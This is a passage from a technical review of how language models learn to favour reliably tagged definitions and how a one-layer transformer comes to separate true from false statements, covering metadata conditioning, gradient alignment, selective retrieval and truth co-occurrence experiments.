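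The scoring also matters, because the same difference in learning would look half as large in the number task. Suppose a network has internalised a fraction *f* of the definitions and guesses on the rest. It scores about *f* on questions that ask for a name, because guessing almost never works, and ½ + ½*f* on yes-or-no questions, because half the guesses are right. If it internalises 30% of the definitions with one tag and 20% with the other, the gap is ten percentage points on the name questions and five on the yes-or-no questions.

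In this experiment, "without pre-training" means without training on general text. The first stage is itself a kind of prior training, so the network's weights are far from random when the second stage begins. By then, the network has made 100 passes through 76,800 questions and 6,400 definitions, and has learned to recognise numbers in a list, connect aliases with numbers and treat the two tags differently. The first stage is necessary because a network that started with the second would have no basis for favouring either of two arbitrary tokens.

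This shows that implicit meta-learning doesn't require pre-training. Pythia-2.8B may still rely on what it learned from general text, because both ways of learning from the tags would produce the same order of scores.

Measuring what pre-training adds would require running the same tag task on a pre-trained model and on one trained from scratch, and no published study appears to have done so. The comparison would take little compute, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues report that each run of the number task took about three hours on one graphics processor.

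The closest comparisons come from other tasks, and their results are mixed. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to answer questions that require a chain of several facts without writing out the intermediate steps. One version started from random weights and the other from the pre-trained model, with the same training data and settings. On the larger datasets, both needed ten times as much data for chains of three facts and a hundred times as much for chains of four. On the smaller datasets, the pre-trained model did worse. It scored only 93.7% on chains of two, though it could reach 100% on chains of three with ten times the data.

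So pre-training gave no visible advantage there. But the two versions also encoded word positions differently, so the paper warns that the comparison can't isolate the effect of pre-training.

Pre-training did help in *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024), which trained models on sequences of examples that rewarded them for learning from earlier examples in the same prompt. A pre-trained GPT-2 beat models trained from scratch in three of four settings. It gained less from this training than they did, presumably because it had already picked up some of the same ability from general text. But these results concern in-context learning, and a tag in the prompt is easier to handle than one that affects what a model stores in its weights.

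If the second pattern carried over to tags, a pre-trained model would do better overall, but less of its performance would come from the first stage. If the first pattern carried over, a pre-trained model might do no better on a task as artificial as the number lists. Neither study gives much reason to expect one outcome over the other.

### Labels for sources during pre-training

Other researchers have studied whether a model learns more during pre-training if each document has a label naming its source. These models also start from random weights, so any use they make of the labels must come from pre-training.

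In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, all but the last chosen at random. Because they generated every fact, they could estimate how many bits of information about these people a model had stored per weight. Models stored about two bits per weight after each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit after 100 times.

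They then mixed junk biographies in with the useful ones. One-eighth of the training text described the people of interest, whose facts still appeared 100 times each. The rest described people from a pool of 100 million, so large that a given person rarely came up more than once or twice. The model's capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Even when those facts appeared 300 times each, capacity was a third of what it was without the junk.

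Adding a single special token to the start of every useful biography undid most of this damage. With 100 appearances, capacity was only two times lower than without junk, and with 300 it matched the level that 100 appearances gave without junk. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to the address wikipedia.org at the top of every Wikipedia paragraph. The model started from random weights and had no instructions about the token, so it must have learned during training that the token marked text worth learning.

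The similarity to the define tags is clear, but "useful" means something different here. The junk biographies were as true as the others, but they described people who would hardly ever come up again, so a model gained almost nothing by storing them. When 7/8 of the text instead described the same 1,000 people over and over, it did no harm. The special token therefore marked facts that would recur, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that their tags mark consistency with other data rather than frequency.

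Allen-Zhu and Li measured how well the model stored the same biographies that had taught it the value of the token. Storing them lowered its training error, so training directly rewarded the model for favoring them. The experiment is good evidence that an untrained network can learn to use a source label, and that the benefit can be large. But it has no second stage to test whether the model would then learn more from a new biography with the same label if nothing rewarded it for doing so.

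Ordinary pre-training provides no such labels. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, note that models usually learn from documents without information about where they came from, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by style. A model could learn to distinguish encyclopaedias from fan fiction this way, but it would have a harder time with two news sites that have similar styles and differ only in accuracy.

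Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, added the labels to real web text. For the first 90% of training, every document began with its website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org. They left the addresses out of the last 10% because a model trained with addresses throughout did badly when tested without them. It averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained the ordinary way.

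With the full method, a model with 1.6 billion weights scored 56.7% after 160 billion tokens. A model with ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. Gao and colleagues could run each experiment only once, so a difference of a few tenths of a point means little. But they found gains at four model sizes and on three collections of web text.

Gao and colleagues then replaced each address with a random string, so that every document from Wikipedia, for example, began with the same string. The model again scored 56.7%. This is the closest parallel to the define tags in realistic pre-training, because the model could learn what a string meant only from the documents that followed it. When they kept only the ending of the address, such as "org", the score fell to 56.2%, apparently because an ending shared by millions of unrelated sites gives too little information about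 any of them.

Gao and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the results. The model may have learned to give priority to documents from useful sources, which would resemble implicit meta-learning. Or the labels may only have helped it organise the text into groups, with no information about the quality of any group. The results therefore don't show that the model learned which websites to rely on. Only one of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, is specifically about common falsehoods. The model scored 38.5% on it with the labels and 35.2% without them, a difference that could easily be chance given a single run and at most 1,000 questions.

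Later work fits the second explanation better. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared web addresses with two other kinds of label, a score for the document's quality and a description of its topic and format. A model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained the ordinary way on 100 billion. Neither the quality scores nor the topic and format labels made a noticeable difference. If the benefit came from knowing which documents to rely on, a quality score should have been one of the most helpful labels.

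The quality scores may also have failed because they were too coarse. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels speed up pre-training and coarse ones don't, and a quality score is coarse compared with a website's address. The scores might also add little that a model can't already infer from the text. So these results count against the idea that the models learned to trust good sources, but they don't rule it out.

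Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on text from artificial grammars, so the experimenters knew which hidden rules had produced each document. Labels at the start of the documents improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on tasks with short prompts. According to the paper, a model trained with labels gets less practice at working out the hidden rules from the text, and a short prompt contains little evidence of those rules.

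## Explanations of why models learn more from the reliable tag

The number task shows that a network can learn to favour the reliable tag without training on any general text, but not how this happens. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the lack of a conclusive explanation the main limitation of their work. They discuss three possible explanations, and another group has since added a fourth. Some of these require only that the network reduce its error, while others make most sense if the model already has a notion of truth it can attach the tags to.

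### Gradient alignment

When a network trains on a document, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one number for each weight. Each number gives how fast the error on that document would change as that weight increased. The program then moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. The network uses the same weights for every document, so a step that lowers the error on one document can also change the error on another.

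In a network with only two weights, the gradient for the definition "bgn Darwin" might be (3, 4), and the gradient for a question about bgn's occupation, with the answer "scientist", might be (4, 3). With a step size of 0.01, training on the definition changes the weights by (−0.03, −0.04). The error on the question changes by about 4 × (−0.03) + 3 × (−0.04) = −0.24, so the model improves on a question it has not trained on.

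Suppose the definition "qwe Curie" also has the gradient (3, 4), but the gradient for the question about qwe is (4, −3). The same step changes the error on this question by 4 × (−0.03) − 3 × (−0.04) = 0. The model learns both definitions equally well, but only the one about Darwin helps it answer the related question.

The inner product of the two gradients for bgn is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each gradient has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For qwe, both measures are zero.

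According to the gradient alignment hypothesis, the first stage of training moves the network to weights at which definitions with the reliable tag resemble the Darwin case and those with the unreliable tag resemble the Curie case. Krasheninnikov and colleagues base this on a 2021 analysis by Smith and colleagues, which found that ordinary training on small batches of documents favours weights at which gradients vary little between batches. Aligning the gradients of a definition and its questions does less harm when the two agree than when they conflict. The pressure towards alignment could therefore affect definitions with the reliable tag more, and the model would then learn more from a new definition with that tag in the second stage.

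MAML is a meta-learning algorithm designed to find weights from which later training generalises well. Nichol and colleagues argued in 2018 that encouraging gradient alignment is key to how it works. In the tag experiment, ordinary training would produce a similar result, though no one designed it to.

To test the hypothesis, Krasheninnikov and colleagues computed this average:

alignment = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (1/*k*) Σⱼ ρ(∇Defᵢ, ∇QAᵢⱼ)

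Here *n* is the number of definitions, *k* is the number of questions for each, ∇ is the gradient over all the model's weights, and ρ is a similarity measure. The formula compares each definition with its own questions, then averages over the questions and then over the definitions. They applied it to the second-stage aliases while the model was still in the first stage and had not yet trained on anything about those aliases.

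The cosine similarity and inner product between the gradients were both higher for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one. But the squared distance between the gradients was either no different or slightly larger for the reliable tag, and a larger distance would mean less alignment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this is because the gradients for the reliable tag were longer. Length has no effect on cosine similarity but a large effect on distance. For example, the vectors (6, 8) and (8, 6) have a cosine similarity of 0.96 and a squared distance of 8, while the shorter vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0 and a squared distance of 2.

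This disagreement is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems. The analysis by Smith and colleagues concerns the variance of gradients, which depends on squared distances, but it applies to the data the network is training on. For the first-stage aliases, all three measures showed more alignment with the reliable tag. For new aliases, the inner product is the most relevant measure because it shows most directly whether a training step on the definition improves the answers.

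A more serious problem is that the inner product is nearly the same thing as the effect it is meant to explain. If a small step on a reliably tagged definition improves the answers more, that is already implicit meta-learning on a small scale. The measurement is still useful because it shows that the difference exists before the second stage begins, but it doesn't show what produced the difference. It also matches actual training only approximately, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues mainly used Adafactor, a training method that rescales the gradient before each step.

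Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for the cause of the tag effect by training Pythia-2.8B with different batch sizes, on all the data in one stage, until it stopped improving. In the analysis by Smith and colleagues, the pressure towards similar gradients is inversely proportional to batch size, so large batches should weaken the effect. The gap between the tags did shrink as the batches grew, and it practically disappeared at about 16,000 documents per batch, which is nearly the whole dataset.

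However, accuracy also fell for every group of aliases. A model that answers few questions correctly can show only a small accuracy gap between tags, so the experiment can't establish whether the gap shrank because alignment was lost or because the model learned less overall. With the smaller Pythia-1B, larger batches also tended to weaken the effect, but the trend may have started to reverse at a batch size of 32. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that alignment is probably part of the mechanism, but they don't know what causes the alignment.

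Gradient alignment does not require a prior notion of truth. A network with random weights also has gradients, and the hypothesis requires only that some definitions help to predict the answers and others don't, as in the number task.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a more complete theory of a related ability in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, based on a different side effect of training. They trained a one-layer transformer on symbols standing for statements such as "Alice lives in Paris" and "Alice speaks French". The training data contained both the city and the language for some names, but only the city for others. The network learned to predict the missing languages.

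Huang and colleagues trace this ability to gradient descent's tendency to find weight matrices with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be lower when a few shared patterns account for the whole matrix. One rule linking Paris to French gives a smaller norm than a separate entry for every Parisian. When they merged two of the network's matrices into one, the ability disappeared, although the merged version can represent everything the original can. So a side effect of training can determine whether a network builds on a fact or only repeats it, even without pre-training. But the task contains no sources of different reliability, so the result can't explain a preference for one tag.

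### Selective retrieval

According to the selective retrieval hypothesis, the difference arises when the model answers questions. In the first stage, the model stores definitions in its weights, slightly differently depending on their tag, and learns to retrieve them when it answers questions. Because retrieving "xyz Cleopatra" helps it answer and retrieving "abc Socrates" doesn't, it learns to retrieve definitions with the reliable tag more often. In the second stage, the model stores each new definition similarly to older ones with the same tag, so it also retrieves the new definitions with the reliable tag more often.

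The retrieval explanation would fit the finding that the model could reproduce the definitions equally well for both tags. It is also compatible with gradient alignment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that alignment could explain why training produces the effect, while retrieval could explain how the weights implement it.

If the model decides whether to use a definition by its tag, its activations should contain some trace of the tag while it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for this trace with linear probes. They gave the model test questions about aliases from the first stage and trained one probe to predict whether an alias had been defined, and another to predict which tag its definition had carried. All the aliases were three tokens long, all the questions were of the same type, and the researchers tested the probes on aliases not used to train them. Guessing would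 give 50% accuracy.

Both probes failed when definitions used the standard order (tag, alias, name) but succeeded when the order was alias, tag, name. This is probably another result of next-token prediction, because a model learns to predict the tag from the alias only if the tag comes after the alias.

Implicit meta-learning appears in both orders, so it doesn't seem to need a readable trace of the tag. In a 2024 summary of their work, Krasheninnikov and colleagues call selective retrieval "wrong / incomplete as stated". The reliable tag always goes with a consistent definition in this experiment, so the probe that failed to detect the tag also failed to detect consistency. When the model answers, it is therefore probably not working out whether the alias's definition was true.

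"Probably" is necessary because a linear probe can miss information that the activations contain in a more complicated form. The probe failed to detect whether an alias had a definition at all, even though consistent definitions improved the model's answers and so must have affected its activations somehow. The definition "xyz Cleopatra" may push the activations towards Cleopatra, and another may push them towards Mozart, without causing any change that all defined aliases share.

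Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found that probes can recover some of a model's training history even when the training data is very similar throughout. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on six sets of questions about aliases of famous people, one set after another. A linear probe could tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy. The direction the probe found was nearly the same in separate runs, which led them to suspect that pre-training had already created it. Whether it would appear in a model trained from scratch is an open question.

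So the failed tag probes don't show that linear probes are generally unable to detect how a model learned about an alias. But *Fresh in memory* also includes a harder test, in which every alias appeared in two stages, with different questions in each. Probes were then only about 60% accurate at identifying the stage in which a particular question had appeared. A define tag appears in just one document per alias, so it may be closer to this harder case.

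Krasheninnikov and colleagues also consider a version of selective retrieval in which the model doesn't check the tag. The model might always retrieve from the place where it stores reliable definitions. It would then retrieve random noise for an alias with an unreliable definition or none. They find this plausible but are puzzled that the probes couldn't distinguish noise from a real definition.

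Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) show in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* that where a model stores a fact affects what it can infer from that fact. They taught OLMo-7B, an open pre-trained model with 32 layers, facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and tested it on implications, such as the language spoken in John Doe's city. They measured the average rank of the right answer among the options, where 0 is first place. When they trained only the last eight layers, the model still recalled the facts perfectly, but the average rank for the implications worsened from 0.00 to 6.50. Without any training on the facts, it was 9.25.

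This is the same split as in the tag experiment, where the model could reproduce both kinds of definition but used one kind more. Perhaps the model stores reliably tagged definitions in parts of the network where it can build on them. But *Dynamic Weight Grafting* identifies two routes by which models retrieve facts learned in fine-tuning, one while the model reads the name in a question and one just before it answers. In some cases either route is enough, so a model that suppressed definitions with the unreliable tag might have to do so on both.

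Feng and colleagues also studied how models learn to retrieve facts. They hypothesized that models learn this by training on the implications of facts they have already stored. To test this, they invented the verbs "dax" and "wug" and assigned a random animal to each city. If Tokyo's animal was the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models trained on the facts first, or on facts and implications mixed together, could later draw such implications about new people. Models trained on the implications first were much worse at this, although they had learned the training sentences just as well.

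In a second test, they isolated the change in weights from learning the implications after the facts and added it to a copy of the model trained on a different assignment of people to cities. The average rank of the animal that followed from the new assignment improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When they instead added the change from training on the implications alone, the rank improved only to 8.38. The first change must therefore have included a way to get from a stored city to its animal, as well as some memorised answers.

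The first stage of the tag experiment can train the model in the same way. Questions about xyz are implications of a definition that the model may already have stored, so they can teach it to retrieve definitions with the reliable tag. Retrieving the definition of abc does not help the model answer questions about abc. If this explanation is right, the tag effect should weaken when all the questions in the first stage come before all the definitions. Feng and colleagues did not use tags, so their results support this explanation only indirectly.

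Selective retrieval doesn't require a prior notion of truth either. The model only has to learn that using one kind of stored material lowers its error. Models learned to use the link between Tokyo and tigers even though it was arbitrary, but they had already learned from pre-training that Tokyo is a city.

### Tags that come to mean "is" and "is not"

A more intuitive explanation is that the model learns what the tags mean. After the first stage, the reliable tag means something like "is" or "the following statement is true", and the unreliable tag means "is not" or "the following statement is false". In the second stage, the model in effect reads "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe isn't Curie", which would explain why it connects bgn with Darwin more strongly than qwe with Curie.

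Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider this an insightful interpretation but not a proper explanation, because it would not have been enough to predict the result. "Curie" is the right continuation after qwe whether the tag means "is" or "is not", so the second stage doesn't reward the network for taking the meaning into account. A model that understood the tags could use them when a definition was in its prompt, but this doesn't explain why the meaning should change what the model learns from a definition.

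In the two-stage experiment, the model learned names better from a tag it had never seen than from the reliable one. This is also hard to explain if the reliable tag had come to mean "is", because it should then have worked at least as well as a string with no meaning.

In a footnote, Krasheninnikov and colleagues report a run that tests part of this account. They trained only on the second-stage definitions and replaced the random tags, which are meant to exclude the influence of prior word meaning, with "is" and "is not". This training could not teach the model that one marker was more reliable than the other, because all the definitions were equally consistent and there were no questions. Any systematic difference therefore had to come from what the model had learned about these words in pre-training.

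The model learned more from the "is" statements when tested on the name behind an alias. On questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived, "is" had no advantage. Random tags with a first stage produced a gap on both kinds of question. So pre-trained word meaning can affect what a model learns, but in this run it produced a gap on only one of the two kinds of question.

However, the comparison is weakened because skipping the first stage also removed all the practice in answering questions about aliases. A model without this practice may be unable to get from an alias to a person and then to a country, whichever words introduced the definition. A fairer test would first train the model on definitions without tags, together with their questions, and only then introduce "is" and "is not". The footnote gives no scores, so the size of the advantage on the name questions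 is unknown.

The tag-meaning account requires a prior notion of truth only if the model attaches the tags to a concept it already has. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, show what this might look like. In one task, they trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose the safe option in various scenarios, without labels showing which option was safe. At the layer they examined, the training had added almost the same direction to the model's activations for every token, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The words most closely linked to this direction included "cautious" and "lowering".

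Wang and colleagues suggest, as a "fuzzy hypothesis", that the original model already represents the concept and that fine-tuning pushes the activations towards it. If something similar happened with define tags, a pre-trained model could connect the reliable tag to an existing direction for truth. However, they did not study tags, and some of their results fit the hypothesis less well. In tasks where a codename stood for a city or a mathematical function, the vector that worked was usually very different from the one that separates the codename from the actual city or function.

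A network trained from scratch on the number task starts with no word for "is" and no concept of truth. It can still learn to use one tag as people use "is", but saying that the tag means "is" then only describes what the network does with it and doesn't explain why.

### Out-of-context abduction

Abduction is inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and infers that it rained. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, propose that the tag effect is abduction. In their account, the definitions are facts the model has stored, the answers are observations, and the reliability of each source is the hypothesis that explains why some definitions fit the answers and others don't.

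Imran and colleagues studied chatbots rather than tags. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl prefers words that begin with a vowel. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' replies. The researchers then put sample replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

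GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time when it had seen no replies, and at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies. This is good evidence of abduction for one chatbot, although the model was clearly already biased towards that name. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and it was less likely to call itself Axolotl after replies full of vowels than after no replies. GPT-4o mini did not identify any of the three.

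In another experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies in which a growing share of words began with a vowel. A version that had earlier learned the descriptions of the chatbots reached a share of 50% after four rounds, while a version without the descriptions needed all seven. The first version also called itself Axolotl more often than before during the first five rounds, but less often after that. They suggest that it may have forgotten the earlier material. GPT-4o mini again showed no significant benefit.

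The second experiment is more relevant because it shows that earlier statements can change how quickly a model learns from later examples. The tag experiment reverses the order, with question-and-answer data affecting what the model learns from later statements. Abduction could describe how the model infers from the first-stage answers that one tag is reliable. But the second stage contains no new answers to explain, so abduction leaves the same gap as the explanation based on tag meaning.

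Imran and colleagues propose two mechanisms for abduction. The model might infer a description from the replies and then recall the name that goes with it, or the replies might activate the description and the name together. Both mechanisms require strong associations between abstract descriptions and concrete examples, which Imran and colleagues expect models to learn in pre-training. The networks in the number task had no pre-training, so if they also used abduction, they must have learned the associations between definitions and answers during the first stage.

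## How a small transformer comes to separate true from false

Even if a define tag attaches to a truth direction that a pre-trained model already has, that doesn't explain how the direction arose. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network only on short sequences of symbols, and it developed such a direction. The network is small enough that its calculation can be followed with pencil and paper.

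### Why tracking truth could help to predict text

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction indirectly rewards a model for noticing that a sentence is false. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. If so, a model that can tell whether one statement is true can better predict the next. In their example, a text includes the claim that the moon landing was a hoax. A model that recognises this claim as false can give more probability to a continuation with the claim that the Earth is flat.

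For evidence, they used *MAVEN-FACT* (2024), a dataset by Li, Peng and colleagues that labels every event mentioned in an article. They kept the 71,274 events labeled "certain", which came from 2,913 articles, and found that 2.09% were "certain-false", meaning they certainly did not happen. If these events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

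This is poor evidence for the hypothesis, because a certain-false event is not a false statement. Li and colleagues told their annotators to go by the text and ignore what they knew about the world. If an article says that an army did not attack a city, the attack is a certain-false event, although the sentence may be true. If a hoax article says that a film studio staged the moon landing, the staging counts as a fact. The figures therefore show that articles that deny one event are more likely to deny another. The labelling may account for part of even this pattern, since two groups of annotators disagreed on 3.9% of events, which is a larger share than the whole certain-false category.

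The hypothesis is still plausible, because a writer who is wrong about vaccines in one sentence is probably more likely than average to be wrong about them in the next. But testing it would require a corpus in which someone has checked whether the statements are true.

### The gain from tracking truth

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether co-occurrence is enough to produce a truth direction by building that co-occurrence into artificial data. Each training sequence has four tokens, *x y x′ y′*. The tokens *x* and *x′* are subjects, such as "the capital city of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and *y* and *y′* are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Each subject *x* has one correct attribute, *g(x)*. With probability ρ, the truth rate, both attributes in a sequence are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from the list of attributes.

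No tag or style marks a sequence as false, so when the network predicts the second attribute, its only evidence of whether the sequence is true or false is whether the first attribute was right.

Suppose the network has memorised all the facts and there are *A* attributes, where *A* is large. If it ignores the first pair, its best prediction gives a probability of about ρ to the correct second attribute and spreads the rest evenly. Its error is then −log ρ on a true sequence and log *A* − log(1 − ρ) on a false one. If it checks the first pair, it can be certain of the correct attribute in a true sequence, with an error of zero, and spread its prediction evenly over all attributes in a false one, with an error of log *A*. The average difference between the two strategies is:

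gain = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This quantity is the binary entropy of ρ. With logarithms to base 2, it is in bits:

| Truth rate ρ | Gain per sequence (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 |
| 0.999 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0 |

Most of the experiments use a truth rate of 0.99. At this rate, a network that ignores the first pair loses 6.64 extra bits on each false sequence, because it assigns nearly all its probability to an attribute that is no likelier than the others. It loses only 0.0145 extra bits on each true sequence. So although false sequences make up only 1% of the data, they account for about four-fifths of the gain from using the first pair.

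Training rewards the network for being less confident in its predictions after a falsehood. The false attributes are random, so the network can't learn which falsehood comes next, as a model could in the moon-landing example. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real falsehoods are far from random. People who are wrong about the capital of Australia, for example, usually say Sydney.

### How one layer detects a mismatch

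The simplest version of the network has 20 subjects and 20 attributes. Each token has its own coordinate, so a vector lists how much of each token it contains. The network has one set of coordinates for tokens it reads, written as in(France), and another for tokens it might output, written as out(Paris). It also has a coordinate for each of the three positions from which it makes a prediction.

At each position, the network multiplies the vectors of all the tokens so far by a matrix *W* and averages the results. It adds this average to the vector of the current token and its position, then divides the resulting vector by its length. Transformers commonly include a similar normalisation step. The output coordinates are the scores for each possible next token, and a standard function turns them into probabilities.

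Training changes only *W*, which starts as all zeros. After training with a truth rate of 0.8, *W* treated subjects and attributes in opposite ways:

*W* in(*x*) = −*a*₁ in(*x*) + *b*₁ out(*g(x)*)

*W* in(*y*) = *a*₂ in(*g*⁻¹(*y*)) − *b*₂ out(*y*)

Here *g*⁻¹(*y*) is the subject that attribute *y* belongs to, and all four coefficients are positive. A subject raises the score of the attribute that the network has memorised for it and lowers the subject's own score. An attribute raises the score of its subject and lowers the attribute's own score.

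With every coefficient equal to 1, a true pair and a false pair give these results:

| | France, Paris | France, Rome |
|---|---|---|
| From the subject | −in(France) + out(Paris) | −in(France) + out(Paris) |
| From the attribute | +in(France) − out(Paris) | +in(Italy) − out(Rome) |
| Sum | 0 | −in(France) + in(Italy) + out(Paris) − out(Rome) |

When the recalled attribute matches the observed one, everything cancels. When they differ, four terms remain.

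At the attribute's position, the network averages over two tokens, which halves the sum. The two positions' contributions to this average cancel. For the true pair, the total is in(Paris) plus the coordinate for position 2, which has length √(1 + 1) = √2 ≈ 1.41. For the false pair, the total is in(Rome), the same position coordinate and four terms of size ½, which has length √(1 + 1 + 4 × ¼) = √3 ≈ 1.73.

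Normalisation then divides each vector by its length. The position coordinate was 1 in both vectors, but it is now 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for the true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for the false one. A linear probe can use this coordinate alone, classifying a pair as true if the value is above about 0.64.

These lengths differ from the ones in the paper's appendix, which gives the squared length for a false pair as 2 + 2*a*² + 2*b*² when the coefficients match, or 6 in this example. The vectors stated a few lines earlier in the appendix give 2 + ½*a*² + ½*b*², or 3. The appendix appears to omit the factor of one quarter that comes from squaring one half. A probe can still separate the pairs, but the mistake makes the separation look larger than it is. In this example, the distance from the threshold to each group is about 0.065, not 0.149.

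Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could separate the true pairs from the false ones at this position without normalisation. Before normalisation, the vectors for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" have the same sum as the vectors for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, so its scores for the two true pairs must also have the same sum as its scores for the two false pairs. It therefore can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it. The two false vectors deviate in opposite directions, but both are longer than the true ones, and normalisation turns this shared difference into one that a linear probe can use.

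The network also uses the mismatch when it predicts the second attribute. Suppose the next subject is Churchill's nationality, and ignore what position contributes to the average. After "France, Paris", "British" scores 0.27 and every other attribute scores zero. After "France, Rome", "British" drops to 0.24 and ties with "Paris", because nothing has cancelled the score for "Paris".

This captures uncertainty only crudely. In a false sequence every attribute is equally likely, so an ideal network would spread its prediction evenly across all of them. This network instead favors "Paris" and "British" equally for Churchill's nationality. In plots of a trained network, however, the preference for these two is much weaker than the preference for the correct attribute in a true sequence.

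### Learning to cancel without any false sequences

For a simplified version of the network without position coordinates, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large training steps are enough to produce the structure of *W*, apart from small errors. The first two steps train the network to predict the first attribute, and the third trains it to predict the second. In the actual training run, the link from a subject to its attribute appeared first, then the subtractions, and finally the link from an attribute back to its subject.

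More surprisingly, the proof also works when the truth rate is 1, so that the network never trains on a false sequence. Roughly, this is because normalisation divides by the total length, so anything left over from the first pair lowers the score of the correct second attribute. Training therefore favours removing the leftovers. When every pair is true, the network can do this by cancelling the recalled Paris against the observed one. When it is then given "France, Rome", the cancellation fails and leaves a longer vector.

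In experiments with this network, training on true sequences alone produced a truth direction. But the network's attention was fixed to average over all the tokens, whereas a real transformer learns its attention. When Ravfogel and colleagues let the network learn its attention at a truth rate of 1, the attention soon concentrated on the current token and away from the first pair. This makes sense, because a pair that is always true doesn't help predict the next one. The network then had no information about whether the first pair was true, and no truth direction appeared.

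A very small share of errors was enough to prevent this. At a truth rate of 0.999, a truth direction still emerged, although it took longer than at lower rates. The paper shows mathematically why training on true sequences draws attention to the current token, but according to the paper, this doesn't explain why the network keeps attending to the first pair when a few sequences are false. The entropy calculation suggests a reason. Attending to the first pair reduces entropy by 0.011 bits per sequence at a truth rate of 0.999, but not at all at a truth rate of 1.

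### Memorising first, separating later

For their main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the weights of a one-layer network, including its attention and token vectors. The network had 512 subjects and 512 attributes but only 256 numbers in each vector, so the tokens could no longer each have their own coordinate. The truth rate was 0.99, and they trained the network on 50,000 batches of 128 sequences.

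As the network trained, they fitted linear probes to its activations and tested them on equal numbers of true and false sequences. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Learning happened in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, the network memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute in over 99% of true sequences. It predicted the memorised attribute just as confidently in false sequences, where this was a mistake. The truth direction appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the network began to lower the probability of the memorised attribute after a false pair.

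By then the network had trained on about a million sequences, of which about 10,000 were false. Some delay makes sense, because the network must learn to recall attributes before it can compare them with observed ones. But memorisation was nearly complete after 1,000 batches, so most of the delay must have another cause. The small benefit of telling true from false may be part of it, since the direction also took longer to appear at higher truth rates.

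The cancellation took a different form in this network. The vector for a subject was roughly the opposite of the vector for its correct attribute, at least along the direction in which the vectors varied most, so the average of a true pair was close to zero. As in the simpler network, probes could separate true from false only after normalisation.

The results were similar for other numbers of facts, but the size of the vectors mattered. With 128 or 256 numbers per vector, the final AUC at the second subject was between 0.86 and 0.96. With 32, it stayed at about 0.5. At the first attribute, probes did little better than chance at any size (0.49 to 0.62), presumably because the signal didn't help the network until it had to predict the second attribute. In four of five runs, a three-layer network instead computed whether the first pair was true at the first attribute, then copied the result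 to the second subject.

### Sentences about real facts

The next experiment used CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements about things like where people were born and which languages they speak. Ravfogel and colleagues made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same type, such as a different language. They then paired true statements with true ones and false with false, again with a truth rate of 0.99.

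They trained small transformers on these pairs. The transformers had two attention heads and the feed-forward parts that the earlier networks lacked. These models also memorised the facts first and formed a truth direction later. By the end of training, a probe could separate true from false almost perfectly in the last layer, and the models gave less probability to the memorised attribute after a false statement. In a model with only one layer, the probe's score rose, fell and then rose again.

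This is the clearest evidence in the literature that a truth direction doesn't require pre-training on general text. It also suggests that two things pre-training might supply, knowledge of facts and a distinction between true and false, are related, because a network can build the distinction from memorised facts if errors come in groups.

But each model learned only one relation, so a model trained on where people work can only be used to test whether its direction separates true from false statements about workplaces. In large models, strikingly, a single boundary seems to separate true from false statements about both arithmetic and capital cities. Ravfogel and colleagues left generalisation between relations to future work. Truth is also defined by frequency here, as in all their experiments.

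### The same signs in Pythia and Llama

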